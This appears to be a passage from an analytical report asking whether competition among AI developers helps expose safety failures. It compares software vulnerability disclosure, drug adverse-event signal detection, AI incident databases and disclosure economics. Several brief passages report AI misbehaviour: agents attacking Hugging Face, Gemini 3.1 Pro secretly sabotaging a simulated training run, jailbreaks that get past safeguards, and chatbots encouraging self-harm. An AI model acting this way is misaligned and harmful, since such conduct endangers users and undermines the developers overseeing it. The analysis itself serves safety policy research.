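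Since 2025, the team has also named the vendor and product within about a week of each report, without technical details. Willis (2025) explained that this helps companies that build a supplier's component into their own products. A chip maker may have a fix ready long before phone makers pass it on to users, and phone makers who see the early notice know to ask for it.

In the simple model of detection times, such a deadline raises *d*, the probability that a finding reaches other developers, to almost 1, though the finding may take up to 90 days to reach them. But the deadline covers only flaws that outsiders find, not those a vendor finds in its own product.

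### Two studies of rivals and patching speed

Two groups of economists have studied whether competition makes vendors patch faster, and their findings appear to conflict. Both measured how long vendors took to release patches for known flaws, so their results are not direct evidence on whether a plural industry discovers flaws sooner.

*Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) compares how fast vendors patched flaws that affected different numbers of vendors. Vendors patched faster when rivals in the same market had the same flaw, and also when the flaw affected vendors in other markets, who were not competing for their customers.

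*Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2005), an earlier version of the work, estimated the effects of two mechanisms. When one vendor releases a patch, it implicitly reveals the flaw to people who might attack vendors that have not patched yet. This threat brought patches forward by about 24 days. Customers can also compare vendors of similar products and punish the slowest, which brought patches forward by 52 days on average. In favour of concentration, vendors with 10% higher sales of a product patched it about 2.5 days sooner, perhaps because each patch protected more customers.

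Jo (2024) reached a different result in *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security*, which examined web browser patches released between 2009 and 2018. It found that vendors could respond faster in a more concentrated market, though this effect weakened when one vendor was too dominant.

The working paper behind the article, *The effect of competition intensity on software security* (Jo, 2017), gives details for an earlier period. It covers 586 browser flaws that vendors patched between 2007 and 2016. Three outside programmes, including Project Zero, had reported the flaws, so Jo knew when each vendor learned of them. Patches took 100 days on average. They came about 5 days sooner with one fewer competitor in the market, after adjustment for the flaw's type and severity, the software's age, the vendor and the date.

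Jo explains this with a model in which browsers are free and vendors compete only on security. Each vendor chooses a security level

s = √((1 − B) × (n − 1)/n² × a/φ)

where n is the number of vendors, B is the share of users who would never switch, a is the revenue from each user and φ is the cost of security. A monopolist chooses zero, because its users have nowhere else to go. With two vendors, better security wins many users from the other. As more vendors enter, each has less to gain from an improvement and chooses a lower level.

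The total across the industry moves the other way. The model assumes that a vendor spends φs²/2 to reach level s. If a and φ are both 1 and every user is willing to switch, the results are:

| Vendors | Security level of each | Spending by all vendors together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 0.33 | 0.44 |

So even the theory that supports concentration supports having two vendors rather than one. The data cannot show how a monopoly would compare, because between four and eight browsers each had more than 0.5% of the market throughout the period.

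In Jo's 2017 estimates, having one fewer competitor was associated with patching times about 7% shorter for most vendors, but about 21% longer for a vendor with at least 40% of the market. Only 13% of the flaws belonged to vendors that large, and just one of Jo's two statistical methods gave a significant result. Three quarters of all the flaws were in Microsoft's Internet Explorer, so the main estimate largely compares Microsoft with itself in different years. Jo allowed for a steady trend over time, but a change in Microsoft's patching process could still distort the result if it coincided with a change in the number of browsers.

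The two studies can both be right because they examine different variables. Arora and colleagues studied the effect of how many vendors had a particular flaw, which determines whether one vendor's patch can expose another's delay. Jo studied the effect of how many vendors were in the market, whether or not they had the flaw. If a flaw exists only in Internet Explorer, Mozilla cannot expose Microsoft's delay by patching Firefox, and an extra browser only reduces what Microsoft earns from good security.

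The same distinction applies to AI. If a way of bypassing safeguards works on several developers' models, one developer's response should put pressure on the others to respond too. There is less reason to expect that having many competitors helps when a failure affects only one model.

Faster patching by one vendor also puts others that share its code at risk. *The Attack of the Clones* examined 80 flaws in code that two applications shared. The two applications' patches for a flaw came a median of 11 days apart, and at most 118. In the meantime, an attacker could study the first patch to learn how to attack the unpatched application.

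### What publicity adds

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) found in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* that a vendor with an unpatched flaw was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch on any given day if the flaw was public. If the daily chance of a patch were otherwise constant, disclosure would cut an average wait of 100 days to about 40.

Shape of Code (2016) plotted the study's data, which cover 2001 to 2003, and found that the raw curve did not fit the popular belief that publicity makes vendors fix flaws faster. The raw curve mixes flaws of different severity and vendors of different kinds, which the study's statistical model was meant to separate. But because the effect appears only after this adjustment, the finding depends on the model having adjusted for the right factors.

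Jo's browser data suggest the same effect. Patches came about 49 days sooner when the programme that reported the flaw published it on schedule than when it published late. Some of this difference may be reverse causation, because the programmes did not apply their deadlines strictly and may have delayed publication when a vendor was slow. But even if publicity caused only a quarter of the difference, its effect would still be as large as that of removing two competitors.

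A monopolist can still face pressure from publicity, because a university or a security company can set it a deadline to fix a flaw before they publish the details. But it does not face the threat that another vendor will reveal a shared flaw by patching it.

### A company that searches its rivals' products

Google's Project Zero is a lasting example of premise 2. Schoen (2022) reported that the team sent vendors 376 reports under its standard deadline between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 26% went to Microsoft, 23% to Apple and 16% to Google itself. Vendors fixed 93% of the reported bugs. The average fix time fell from 67 days in 2019 to 52 in 2021, according to CPS-VO.

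Google's Project Zero has found hundreds of unpatched flaws in other companies' products, whereas the OpenAI and Anthropic exercise produced no confirmed case of a rival finding a danger first. According to Jo, the team concentrates on flaws that affect Google's products directly or indirectly. Google has a motive to find other companies' flaws that AI developers may lack, because its services are only as safe as the phones and computers that run them. Anthropic's business depends much less on whether OpenAI's models are safe.

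The latest figures are in Project Zero's *reporting transparency* table of 3 November 2026, which lists 107 reports from that year. Vendors had closed 57 of them, 54 (95%) within 90 days. This percentage overstates how often vendors meet the deadline, because many of the other reports were too recent to be late. Among the 46 reports whose deadline had passed, vendors had closed 37 (80%) in time.

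Six of the nine late fixes were for Google's own Android software or Pixel phones. The numbers are small, but they don't support the idea that flaws get fixed sooner when the finder and the vendor have the same owner.

The same table shows that Project Zero filed reports faster than vendors closed them. It filed 51 from January to 24 August and 56 more by the end of October. Vendors closed 27 in that second period, and the number of unresolved reports rose from 21 to 50, of which 33 were Apple's. Most of the 50 were still within their deadline, so the backlog does not yet show that vendors are failing to fix bugs on time.

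Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, reports that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and attributes the increase to language models. Attackers have the same tools and can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. The team is therefore shortening its disclosure deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Shepherd (2026), in *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure*, presents the change as a response to an "AI vulnerability avalanche".

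Vendors told Project Zero that short deadlines could lead a company to fix a minor flaw that had a deadline before a more serious one that didn't, or to give up on deadlines it thought it couldn't meet. The team therefore chose to shorten its deadlines gradually.

Faster detection helps less when a vendor already has a backlog of unrepaired flaws. If the vendor can repair three flaws a week and outsiders report six, doubling the number of searchers makes the backlog grow faster without speeding up repairs. The extra searchers then help mainly if they find the worst flaws and the vendor repairs those first. Several developers would have several repair teams, which helps with flaws that only one product has. But if all the products have the same flaw, each team must repair it separately.

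### How often two searchers find the same flaw

Security researchers use "rediscovery" to mean independently finding a flaw that someone else already knows about. If rediscovery is common, others will soon find a flaw that one company hides. If it is rare, companies that search separately duplicate little work, but a hidden flaw can remain undiscovered by others for years.

Two studies from 2017 give quite different rates of independent rediscovery. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris examined more than 4,300 flaws in software such as the Chrome and Firefox browsers and the Android operating system, and estimated that 15% to 20% had at least two independent discoverers within a year. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart studied a private collection of more than 200 flaws that its owners had kept secret in order to exploit them. Outsiders found and disclosed about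 5.7% of a given stock of such flaws within a year.

Part of the gap comes from what the researchers counted. Herr and colleagues used vendors' records, which show when two people report the same flaw. Ablon and Bogart counted a rediscovery only if it became public, so they missed any flaw that another group had found and kept secret. People who collect flaws for attacks may also prefer obscure ones, which stay usable for longer.

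If the yearly rates stayed constant, other searchers would find about a quarter of hidden flaws within five years at 5.7% a year, and about two thirds at 20%. Both rates are slow compared with a 90-day deadline. On this evidence, developers who search separately will not reliably find what one of them conceals, so premise 3 requires developers to disclose the flaws they find. The low rates favor premise 1, since they suggest that different searchers mostly find different flaws.

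Both studies predate the use of language models to find flaws. Silvanovich writes that these models have raised the risk of several parties finding the same flaw, but gives no rate. The maintainer of curl complained of duplicate reports, but the models in Echo's test mostly found different issues. These findings can both be true if each model tends to find different flaws and many people run the same few models on the same popular program.

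Rediscoveries also arrive more unevenly than an average rate suggests, as Meltdown shows. Meltdown is a flaw in processors, chiefly Intel's, that lets an ordinary program read memory reserved for the operating system. Intel had sold chips with this flaw since about 1995, and for two decades nobody is known to have noticed it. Then three teams found it in 2017. Jann Horn of Project Zero reported it to Intel in June, and researchers at Cyberus Technology and at Graz University of Technology reported it later that year, while Horn's report was still confidential.

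The three discoveries probably had common causes. If each team had had a small, constant chance of finding the flaw every year, three discoveries in one year after two decades with none would be a remarkable coincidence. Researchers had been publishing new ways to extract secrets from the timing of a processor's operations, and in July 2017 Anders Fogh described an unsuccessful attempt at much the same attack, which gave others a place to start. Until those ideas existed, researchers were all prone to miss the flaw, and adding more people who searched in the same way would probably not have helped.

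None of the three teams worked for a chip maker. AMD, Intel's main rival, could not have found Meltdown by testing its own processors, because they were not vulnerable to it. The teams benefited because anyone could buy an Intel chip and experiment on it, which would still have been true if Intel had been a monopolist.

Project Zero made a rare exception to its disclosure deadline for Meltdown, which became public in January 2018, about seven months after Horn's report. Two more teams found the flaw in the meantime, and an attacker could have done the same. TechSpot's *Over 95% of the 1,600 vulnerabilities discovered by Google's Project Zero* quotes Project Zero's view that attackers find the flaws it reports "regularly enough to factor into our disclosure policy".

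### Flaw disclosure for AI models

Longpre and colleagues (2025) argue in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* that AI developers should adopt much of this system. They propose a standard form for reporting flaws, a disclosure programme at each developer that covers more than security bugs, and a shared channel for sending reports to everyone a flaw may affect. The shared channel is the most relevant to industry-wide detection, because a method that gets past one model's safeguards may also work on several others, and the researcher who found it would otherwise have to contact each developer separately.

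Repair is harder to define for AI models than for software. A programmer can often close a software flaw by changing a few lines, then check that the attack no longer works. An AI developer can retrain a model or add a filter, but this usually makes the bad behaviour rarer without ruling it out. Suppose a prompt succeeds 40% of the time before a repair and 2% afterwards. An attacker who can try it 100 times will still succeed twice on average. It is unclear whether such a flaw counts as fixed when a 90-day disclosure deadline expires, or whether publishing the prompt would then do more good than harm.

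Software security researchers have begun to face a milder version of this problem. Project Zero often had to exchange several messages with a vendor before they agreed that a flaw was fixed. Its new policy avoids this by publishing on a set day regardless. AI evaluators could copy that rule, but it would be riskier where no complete repair exists. They could publish the kind of failure and how to test for it, and share the most dangerous prompts only with the developers.

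Deploying a fix is easier in one respect, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can change the safeguards for every user at once, without waiting for them to install anything. It can't do this for a model whose parameters people have downloaded. Like the phone makers who wait for a chip maker's fix, companies that built products on that model must replace it themselves, and many may never learn that they should.

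People who find flaws in AI models are also in a weaker position than those who find flaws in software. Researchers can usually examine software on their own computers, as the discoverers of Meltdown did with processors. Most leading AI models run only on the developer's servers, under terms of service that may forbid the prompts a safety test needs. The developer can suspend the account of anyone who breaks these terms, which is why Longpre and colleagues want developers to promise legal protection to people who test in good faith.

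AI also lacks an agreed identifier for each flaw. In software, a public catalogue numbers known flaws, so two vendors can confirm that they are discussing the same one. Arora and colleagues could compare flaws affecting one vendor with flaws affecting several only because someone had recorded which products shared them. With AI models, one developer may describe a failure as a jailbreak, another as a problem with role-play and a third as excessive helpfulness. All three may have the same failure without recognising it, and nobody can measure how long news of it takes to reach the last developer.

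## Evidence from adverse-event reporting for medicines

Medicine regulators have a shared vocabulary for failures, which AI developers lack. Doctors in different countries can report liver failure under the same standard term, so analysts can count cases across every drug on sale. Regulators pool these reports to find harms that individual doctors and companies would miss. Competing products make these harms easier to find, regardless of how hard each company searches, because analysts can compare each product with the others.

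### From reports to a signal

Trials before approval usually involve too few patients to reveal a harm that affects one person in 10,000. Doctors, patients and manufacturers therefore report suspected harms, called adverse events, once a drug is on sale. In the United States, manufacturers must report them but doctors and patients need not, as Gailmard, Spence and colleagues explain in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*. The American regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), began merging its adverse-event databases into one on 11 March 2026, according to *FDA consolidates adverse events reporting systems* (Al-Faruque, 2026).

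The European Union's database, EudraVigilance, received nearly 1.8 million reports in 2025. Analysts search it for signals, which are information suggesting that a drug may cause a harm that needs investigation. The European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) states that staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail. The agency's expert committee assessed 60 confirmed signals that year, 27 of them from national regulators. About 85% of the 60 were based partly on the pooled reports.

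A count of reports doesn't show how risky a drug is, because the databases don't record how many people took it. A commentary on a drug for dogs, *Musculoskeletal adverse events in dogs receiving bedinvetmab (Librela)*, illustrates this with two human painkillers. Paracetamol had 727 reports in 2024 and meloxicam had 10, but far more people may have taken paracetamol.

Analysts get round the missing totals by comparing shares of reports. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, developed a measure called the proportional reporting ratio. For liver failure, it is

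(liver failures on the drug / all reports on the drug) / (liver failures on other drugs / all reports on other drugs)

Suppose that 30 of the 1,000 reports on one drug, or 3%, concern liver failure. Of the 50,000 reports on the other drugs in the database, 200, or 0.4%, concern liver failure. The ratio is 3 / 0.4 = 7.5, so liver failure is 7.5 times as common among reports on this drug as among reports on the others.

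Evans and colleagues counted a result as a signal if there were at least three cases, the ratio was at least 2, and a chi-squared test gave at least 4, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. They found 481 signals for 15 new drugs with many reports. Of these, 70% were known reactions, 13% probably came from the patients' illness, and 17% needed further evaluation. According to *Reducing the noise in signal detection of adverse drug reactions*, such methods detect signals years earlier than manual ones, though a signal does not prove that the drug caused the harm.

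The ratio can't be calculated if every report in the database concerns the same product. This rarely happens in medicine, because even when only one company sells a drug for a given disease, drugs for other illnesses can serve as a comparison. Rival drugs for the same disease are a better comparison because their users have the same illness, which is therefore less likely to explain a difference between the drugs' reports.

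The number of different products matters for this purpose, not the number of companies. Twenty manufacturers of identical paracetamol tablets add reports but provide no comparison between different products.

The European system also has many manufacturers but a largely centralised search for safety problems, so comparing many products doesn't require many organisations to search the data. Regulators divide the active substances among themselves, and the agency runs a service that reads the medical literature for companies so that several of them don't enter the same case. In 2025, the EU ended a pilot in which manufacturers searched the pooled database for selected substances.

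### When a rival has the same defect

Now suppose the database also contains a sibling drug, which works the same way and damages the liver just as often. It has 300 liver failures in 10,000 reports. Adding it to the comparison group brings that group to 500 liver failures in 60,000 reports, or 0.83%, and the first drug's ratio falls from 7.5 to 3.6. The first drug is as dangerous as before, but its ratio is lower because the comparison group now includes another drug that damages the liver, an effect statisticians call masking.

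| Comparison group for the first drug | Liver failures / reports | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated drugs | 200 / 50,000 | 7.5 |
| Unrelated drugs and a sibling with 10,000 reports | 500 / 60,000 | 3.6 |
| Unrelated drugs and a sibling with 40,000 reports | 1,400 / 90,000 | 1.9 |
| Only the sibling | 300 / 10,000 | 1.0 |

If the sibling dominates the market and has 40,000 reports, the ratio falls to 1.9 and the first drug no longer meets the threshold for a signal. *A Conceptual Approach to the Masking Effect of Measures of Disproportionality* (Maignen, Hauben and colleagues, 2014) shows that the drug with the most reports of a given harm has the strongest masking effect on signals for other drugs.

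Analysts would still find the defect in the dominant sibling, however. Its comparison group contains 230 liver failures in 51,000 reports, so its ratio is about 6.7 no matter how many reports it has. After finding the defect there, analysts could check drugs that work in the same way. If they counted the two siblings as a single group from the start, the ratio would return to 7.5, but they would already have to suspect that the drugs belonged together.

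Masking is common but usually slight. *Assessing the Extent and Impact of the Masking Effect of Disproportionality Analyses* (2014) examined almost 50,000 combinations of a drug and a harm. Another product masked about 60% of them to some degree in EudraVigilance, and 84% in Pfizer's database. Important masking affected only 0.003% of combinations. Even so, removing the product with the strongest masking effect revealed 974 further signals in EudraVigilance, some of them real. A small change in the ratio can push a borderline case over the threshold.

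The higher figure for Pfizer suggests that one company's records make a worse comparison group than everyone's pooled records, though the two databases also differ in other ways.

The choice of comparison matters more when analysts look only within one class of drugs. *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* examines a class in which one drug, methylphenidate, accounts for 51.3% of reports. When the researchers compared the other drugs with methylphenidate alone instead of the whole class, those drugs' signals became 4.8 times stronger. But this change also removed the remaining drugs from the reference group, and those may have had the same harms, so the increase doesn't show that methylphenidate had been hiding the signals.

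So far, having several developers has helped most with failures that their products share. Comparing reports, by contrast, is good at finding a failure that one product has and its rivals lack. If every product has the failure equally often, every ratio is 1 and the failure doesn't stand out. Pooled reports could therefore reveal some failures that developers can't learn about from each other's announcements, but not the shared failures that all of them have missed.

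### Rofecoxib and the other COX-2 inhibitors

COX-2 inhibitors are painkillers that irritate the stomach less than aspirin or ibuprofen. By 2004, American doctors could prescribe three of them: Merck's rofecoxib (Vioxx) and Pfizer's celecoxib (Celebrex) and valdecoxib (Bextra). All three turned out to raise the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

Merck had a warning that its painkiller rofecoxib might harm the heart four years before it withdrew the drug. The FDA approved rofecoxib in 1999, and in 2000 a Merck trial called VIGOR found about twice as many deaths, heart attacks and strokes among patients on rofecoxib as among those on naproxen, an older painkiller. No patients took a placebo, so the trial could not show whether rofecoxib harmed the heart or naproxen protected it. Merck favoured the second explanation and kept selling the drug.

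A later trial, APPROVe, compared rofecoxib with a placebo for up to three years. The risk was again about double, but the two groups began to diverge only after about 18 months of treatment (Jenkins and Seligman, 2005, *Analysis and recommendations for Agency action regarding non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*). Merck withdrew rofecoxib worldwide on 30 September 2004, according to the FDA.

The other two drugs came under suspicion immediately. On the day of the withdrawal, Wolfe's *Statement* for the consumer group Public Citizen described safety problems with both. Science News' *COX-2 inhibitor pulled off market* reported that the medical journal *The Lancet* was asking whether all COX-2 inhibitors shared rofecoxib's risks.

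New trial results soon supported this. In a National Cancer Institute trial, patients who took celecoxib had two to three times as many serious heart problems and strokes as those on a placebo, and the risk was greater at the higher dose. In two trials on patients who had just had heart bypass surgery, valdecoxib roughly doubled the risk. The FDA held a hearing from 16 to 18 February 2005. On 7 April it asked Pfizer to withdraw valdecoxib and asked the makers of all prescription drugs in the wider family, including celecoxib, to add a boxed warning.

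Just over six months passed between rofecoxib's withdrawal and action on its rivals. This supports premise 3, that what one developer finds reaches the rest. But patients in the celecoxib trial had been taking the drug for 33 months on average, so the trial had begun well before rofecoxib was withdrawn. The withdrawal can at most have led people to examine the trial's results sooner.

The case gives less support to premise 2, that competitors test each other's products. Merck's own trials exposed the danger of rofecoxib, and a government institute produced the strongest evidence against Pfizer's celecoxib. Outsiders also had difficulty checking the drugs. According to Worst Pills, Best Pills, a newsletter that warned its readers against valdecoxib, the FDA and Pfizer refused to release unpublished data on the drug, and it took a lawsuit to obtain most of what the newsletter had requested.

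The trials also had a problem much like masking. A trial of about 8,000 patients compared celecoxib with the older painkillers diclofenac and ibuprofen and found no difference in heart risk. This didn't show that celecoxib was safe for the heart, because nobody had run the long placebo trials needed to find out whether the older drugs were. Jenkins and Seligman therefore recommended warnings for the older drugs as well. Similarly, comparing five AI models only with each other can show which is worst without showing whether all five are dangerous.

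Whether all COX-2 inhibitors shared the harm remained open to dispute. Public Citizen's *Petition to Withdraw Celecoxib & Valdecoxib* reviewed 14 trials of five of these drugs and argued that most showed the same effect on the heart. Jenkins and Seligman also thought the evidence best fitted a risk common to the class, but stressed how inconsistent it was. A celecoxib trial nearly identical to the National Cancer Institute's had found almost no extra risk. Jenkins and Seligman recommended withdrawing valdecoxib partly because it also caused more of certain life-threatening skin reactions.

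The most persuasive evidence came from controlled trials rather than pooled reports. Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so when a patient has one, the doctor has little reason to suspect a painkiller. Pooled reporting works better for rare and distinctive harms, such as those skin reactions.

This research shows how competing products can help detect harms, but none of it measures whether harms come to light sooner when more manufacturers compete, or how much sooner. A study could test this by comparing the time from approval to the first warning in drug classes with one manufacturer and in classes with several, after adjusting for the number of patients.

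### How many harms go unreported

Most suspected reactions never reach a database. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. According to the summary in *Why are there deadly drugs?*, the median study found that 94% of reactions went unreported.

Reporting rates vary widely by reaction and place. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a severe skin reaction, only 4% of which were reported to the national programme in six years. In Australian studies, staff reported 71.6% of severe skin reactions at one centre and 47.5% of a group of anaphylactic reactions. Severity alone evidently doesn't guarantee a report. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues,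 2023) updated an earlier review that had strongly linked under-reporting to health professionals' knowledge and attitudes.

If doctors miss the same share of every reaction to every drug, the reporting ratio doesn't change, because the missing reports cancel out. Underreporting still delays detection, because at a reporting rate of 6%, about 50 patients must suffer a reaction before the database contains the three cases that Evans and colleagues required.

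This delay is shorter for products with many users, much as a single AI developer has an advantage from holding all the logs. If a reaction affects one user in 10,000, it takes 500,000 users to produce 50 cases. A drug with a million new users a year would reach that number in six months, while each of five drugs with the same defect and 200,000 new users a year would need two and a half years. A regulator that pooled the five drugs' reports would also need only six months, if it knew which drugs to group.

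Unequal reporting is a more serious problem because it distorts the ratio itself. Publicity about one drug can increase reports on others in its class. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) calls this a ripple effect. Manufacturers can also distort the ratio by disguising the nature of the reactions they report, as did companies described in *Why are there deadly drugs?* If the manufacturer in the first example had filed 20 of its 30 liver failures under a vaguer term, the ratio would have fallen from 7.5 to 2.5.

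### What AI incident databases can and cannot show

Public databases of AI incidents resemble adverse-event reporting systems for medicines, but they rely mostly on the news. The two best known are the AI Incident Database, where volunteers submit articles and editors check them, and a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which uses language models to sort news stories. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD monitor. The OECD monitor also had 5,312 hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to an incident.

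An incident must pass six stages to enter such a database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record the incident and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the incident has to fit the database's definition. If half of the incidents that reached each stage passed it, fewer than 2% would enter the database.

An incident can also appear more than once. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for US cases involving chatbots and self-harm and found 77 entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, three individual cases remained.

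Neither database records how much people use each developer's models, so incident counts are a poor measure of a developer's safety. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) links OpenAI to more incidents than any company that files reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, except Google's parent, Alphabet. It also warns that databases built on media coverage over-represent large, English-speaking companies. OpenAI might have more incidents because its models are worse, because more people use them, or because journalists write about them more.

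Mengesha and colleagues show how much usage figures can change the interpretation of failure counts. They estimated that American users had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 2024, and 12 million in 2025. The number in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but the share fell from 60% to about 33%.

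These estimates can't show which developer's chatbot was safest, because they are based largely on OpenAI's published figures for ChatGPT and depend on the assumption that other companies' chatbots behave similarly. As of May 2026, Google had not published the share of Gemini users who have such conversations.

In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) catalogued 487 public records about AI agents and likewise declined to estimate failure rates. Only 38% of the records involved actual harm; most of the others were vulnerabilities or demonstrations by researchers. A single website was the first source for 75 of the 336 records in their main analysis, and none of those 75 involved harm. A developer whose products interest one energetic researcher can therefore look much worse than its rivals.

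Analysts could in principle calculate reporting ratios for AI without usage figures, by checking whether a failure such as deception makes up a larger share of reports for one developer's models than for its rivals' models. People use rival chatbots for much the same purposes, so the comparison would be closer than one between drugs for different diseases. But the records must name the developer and describe failures in standard terms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which analyses 1,331 incidents involving children, did not code which company provided the system. It also warns that slow harms such as emotional dependence are probably under-counted, because they rarely produce a single event to report. These harms may go unnoticed for much the same reason as the heart attacks caused by rofecoxib.

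Masking would probably be worse for AI than for medicines, because only a few companies make widely used chatbots, while the public version of EudraVigilance covers 4,525 active substances. Mengesha and colleagues put OpenAI's share of use at around 80% at the start of 2024 and 60% by the end of 2025. If ChatGPT and a small rival shared a failure, most of the reports in the rival's comparison group would be about ChatGPT, which could hide the rival's signal. Analysts could still find the failure in ChatGPT if enough other products lacked it.

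### Proposals for reporting AI harms

Several groups have proposed adverse-event systems for AI modelled partly on those for medicines. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) drew on other industries' experience to argue for combining compulsory and voluntary reporting. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a system open to developers and users, so that regulators and companies could coordinate their responses.

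Gailmard and colleagues give the most detailed design. Developers would have to report a narrow set of severe events, such as security breaches and malicious behaviour by a model, while users and companies that build on the models could report lesser harms voluntarily. Regulators would start with few categories, because trivial reports could bury serious ones. They would revise the categories as models changed. Reports on AI in medical devices or aircraft would go to the existing systems for those fields.

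Such a system could use records that only developers have. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can collect comprehensive data on their own systems, but that outsiders can't analyse incidents while those data stay inside the company. Some laws already require certain AI incidents to be reported to authorities. But to compare developers, a regulator would also need to know which model version was involved in each incident and how much people had used it.

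A regulator could run the same system with only one developer, but it would have fewer comparisons to make. It could compare the developer's models with each other, and a failure that first appeared in the newest version would stand out against reports on older ones. A failure present in every version would give a ratio of 1, and the regulator would have no other developer's models for comparison.

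## Incentives to hide failures, with many developers and with one

Any reporting system relies partly on companies that would often rather not report. Premise 4 of the case for several developers is that a developer gains more by revealing failures than by hiding them. Economists have worked out when this is true of sellers in general, and the answer depends at least as much on what buyers know about the sellers as on how many sellers there are.

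### What buyers infer from silence

Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, both from 1981, explain why hiding bad news might fail. Suppose every AI model has a safety score between 0 and 100, all scores are equally likely, and each developer knows its own model's score. A developer can keep the score secret but can't lie about it, because customers can check any score it publishes. Customers pay more for a model they expect to be safer.

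If no developer published its score, customers would assume the average of 50, so every developer above 50 would gain by publishing. The rest would then average 25, so those above 25 would gain by publishing too. This continues until only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain. Economists call this process unravelling. It doesn't require competition, since a monopolist also earns more if its customers know that its score is 60 than if they suspect it is lower.

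Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that unravelling stops early if outsiders can't tell whether a firm has anything to disclose. Suppose that only 75 of 100 developers have tested their models, and that the other 25 can't prove that they haven't. The roughly 25 developers that scored below 33 now stay silent, as do the 25 that never tested. The first group's models average 17 and the second group's average 50. Customers can't tell the two groups apart, so they value any silent developer's model at the overall average of 33. A developer with a score of 20 therefore gains 13 points by staying silent.

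AI is closer to Dye's case than to unravelling. Leading developers publish long safety documents, so customers know that they test, but outsiders rarely know whether a developer has looked for a particular failure. In June 2026, Anthropic had not yet looked at the transcripts it held of three incidents in which its models had reached real organisations, and an outsider could not have distinguished this from concealment.

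When one developer discloses a failure, its rivals' silence becomes more suspicious. After OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, customers could expect every developer that ran similar tests to have checked its records. If the chance that a developer has checked rises from 75% to 96%, it hides scores below 17 instead of scores below 33, so half as many of the developers that checked will hide what they found. This is an advantage of a plural industry, although a regulator or journalist could have a similar effect by publicly asking a monopolist whether it has checked.

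In Dye's model, a developer never loses by testing, because it can always hide a bad result. But if it could be sued or fined for hiding a failure it knows about, testing can hurt it, and it may prefer not to test.

### When rivals reveal more, and when they reveal less

In *Competition in Persuasion* (2017), Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica studied several senders who each choose what to reveal to the same audience. They showed that competition can increase or reduce the information the audience gets. If each sender alone can add any information the whole group could supply, competition never leaves the audience less informed than collusion would. One sender who benefits from revealing a fact is then enough to bring it out, because the others can't take the information back. If some senders can't add everything the group could, competing senders may reveal less than colluding ones.

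The condition roughly holds for AI models already on sale. Anyone can buy access to a rival's model, test it and publish the results, as Anthropic's researchers and their colleagues did when they found Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaging a simulated training run. The condition doesn't hold for unreleased models and internal logs, which only the owner can reveal. Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that senders choose what to investigate before they know the result. That assumption fits a developer that commits to publishing a set of test scores better than one that finds a failure and must decide whether to mention it.

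Competitors also have a reason to conceal what they learn from failed research. *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (2016), by Ufuk Akcigit and Qingmin Liu, models two firms that can each pursue a risky line of research, which may turn out to be a dead end. In the model, a firm that discovers the dead end keeps quiet because it benefits while its rival wastes time repeating the work.

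In AI, hiding a failure could lead a rival to release a dangerous model, which is worse than wasting the rival's time. Suppose a developer finds that a new training method makes its models better at programming but also more deceptive, and abandons the method without telling anyone. A rival may adopt the same method, notice only the better programming and sell the resulting model. A single developer has no reason to hide such a failure from itself, though one of its teams might still fail to tell another. Competing developers also have less reason to hide a failure that could hurt them if a rival repeated it, for example by causing an accident that leads governments to restrict every company's models.

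### Car recalls that come in clusters

Car recalls provide evidence on how rivals affect the timing of bad news. In *Hiding in the Herd*, Mukherjee, Ball and colleagues (2022) analyzed 3,117 US recalls from 1966 to 2013 using a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of another. They found that 73% of recalls came in clusters. A typical cluster began after 16 days without a recall, lasted 34 days, and included 7.6 recalls after the first.

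The share price of the first firm to announce a recall in a cluster fell by as much as 67% more than those of the firms that followed. If a following recall cost a firm 0.6% of its market value, a leading one could cost up to 1%. Firms that followed quickly lost less than those that followed late in the cluster, and the first firm lost more when more time had passed since the last cluster. A firm with a defect to announce therefore had a financial reason to wait for another firm's recall and then quickly announce its own.

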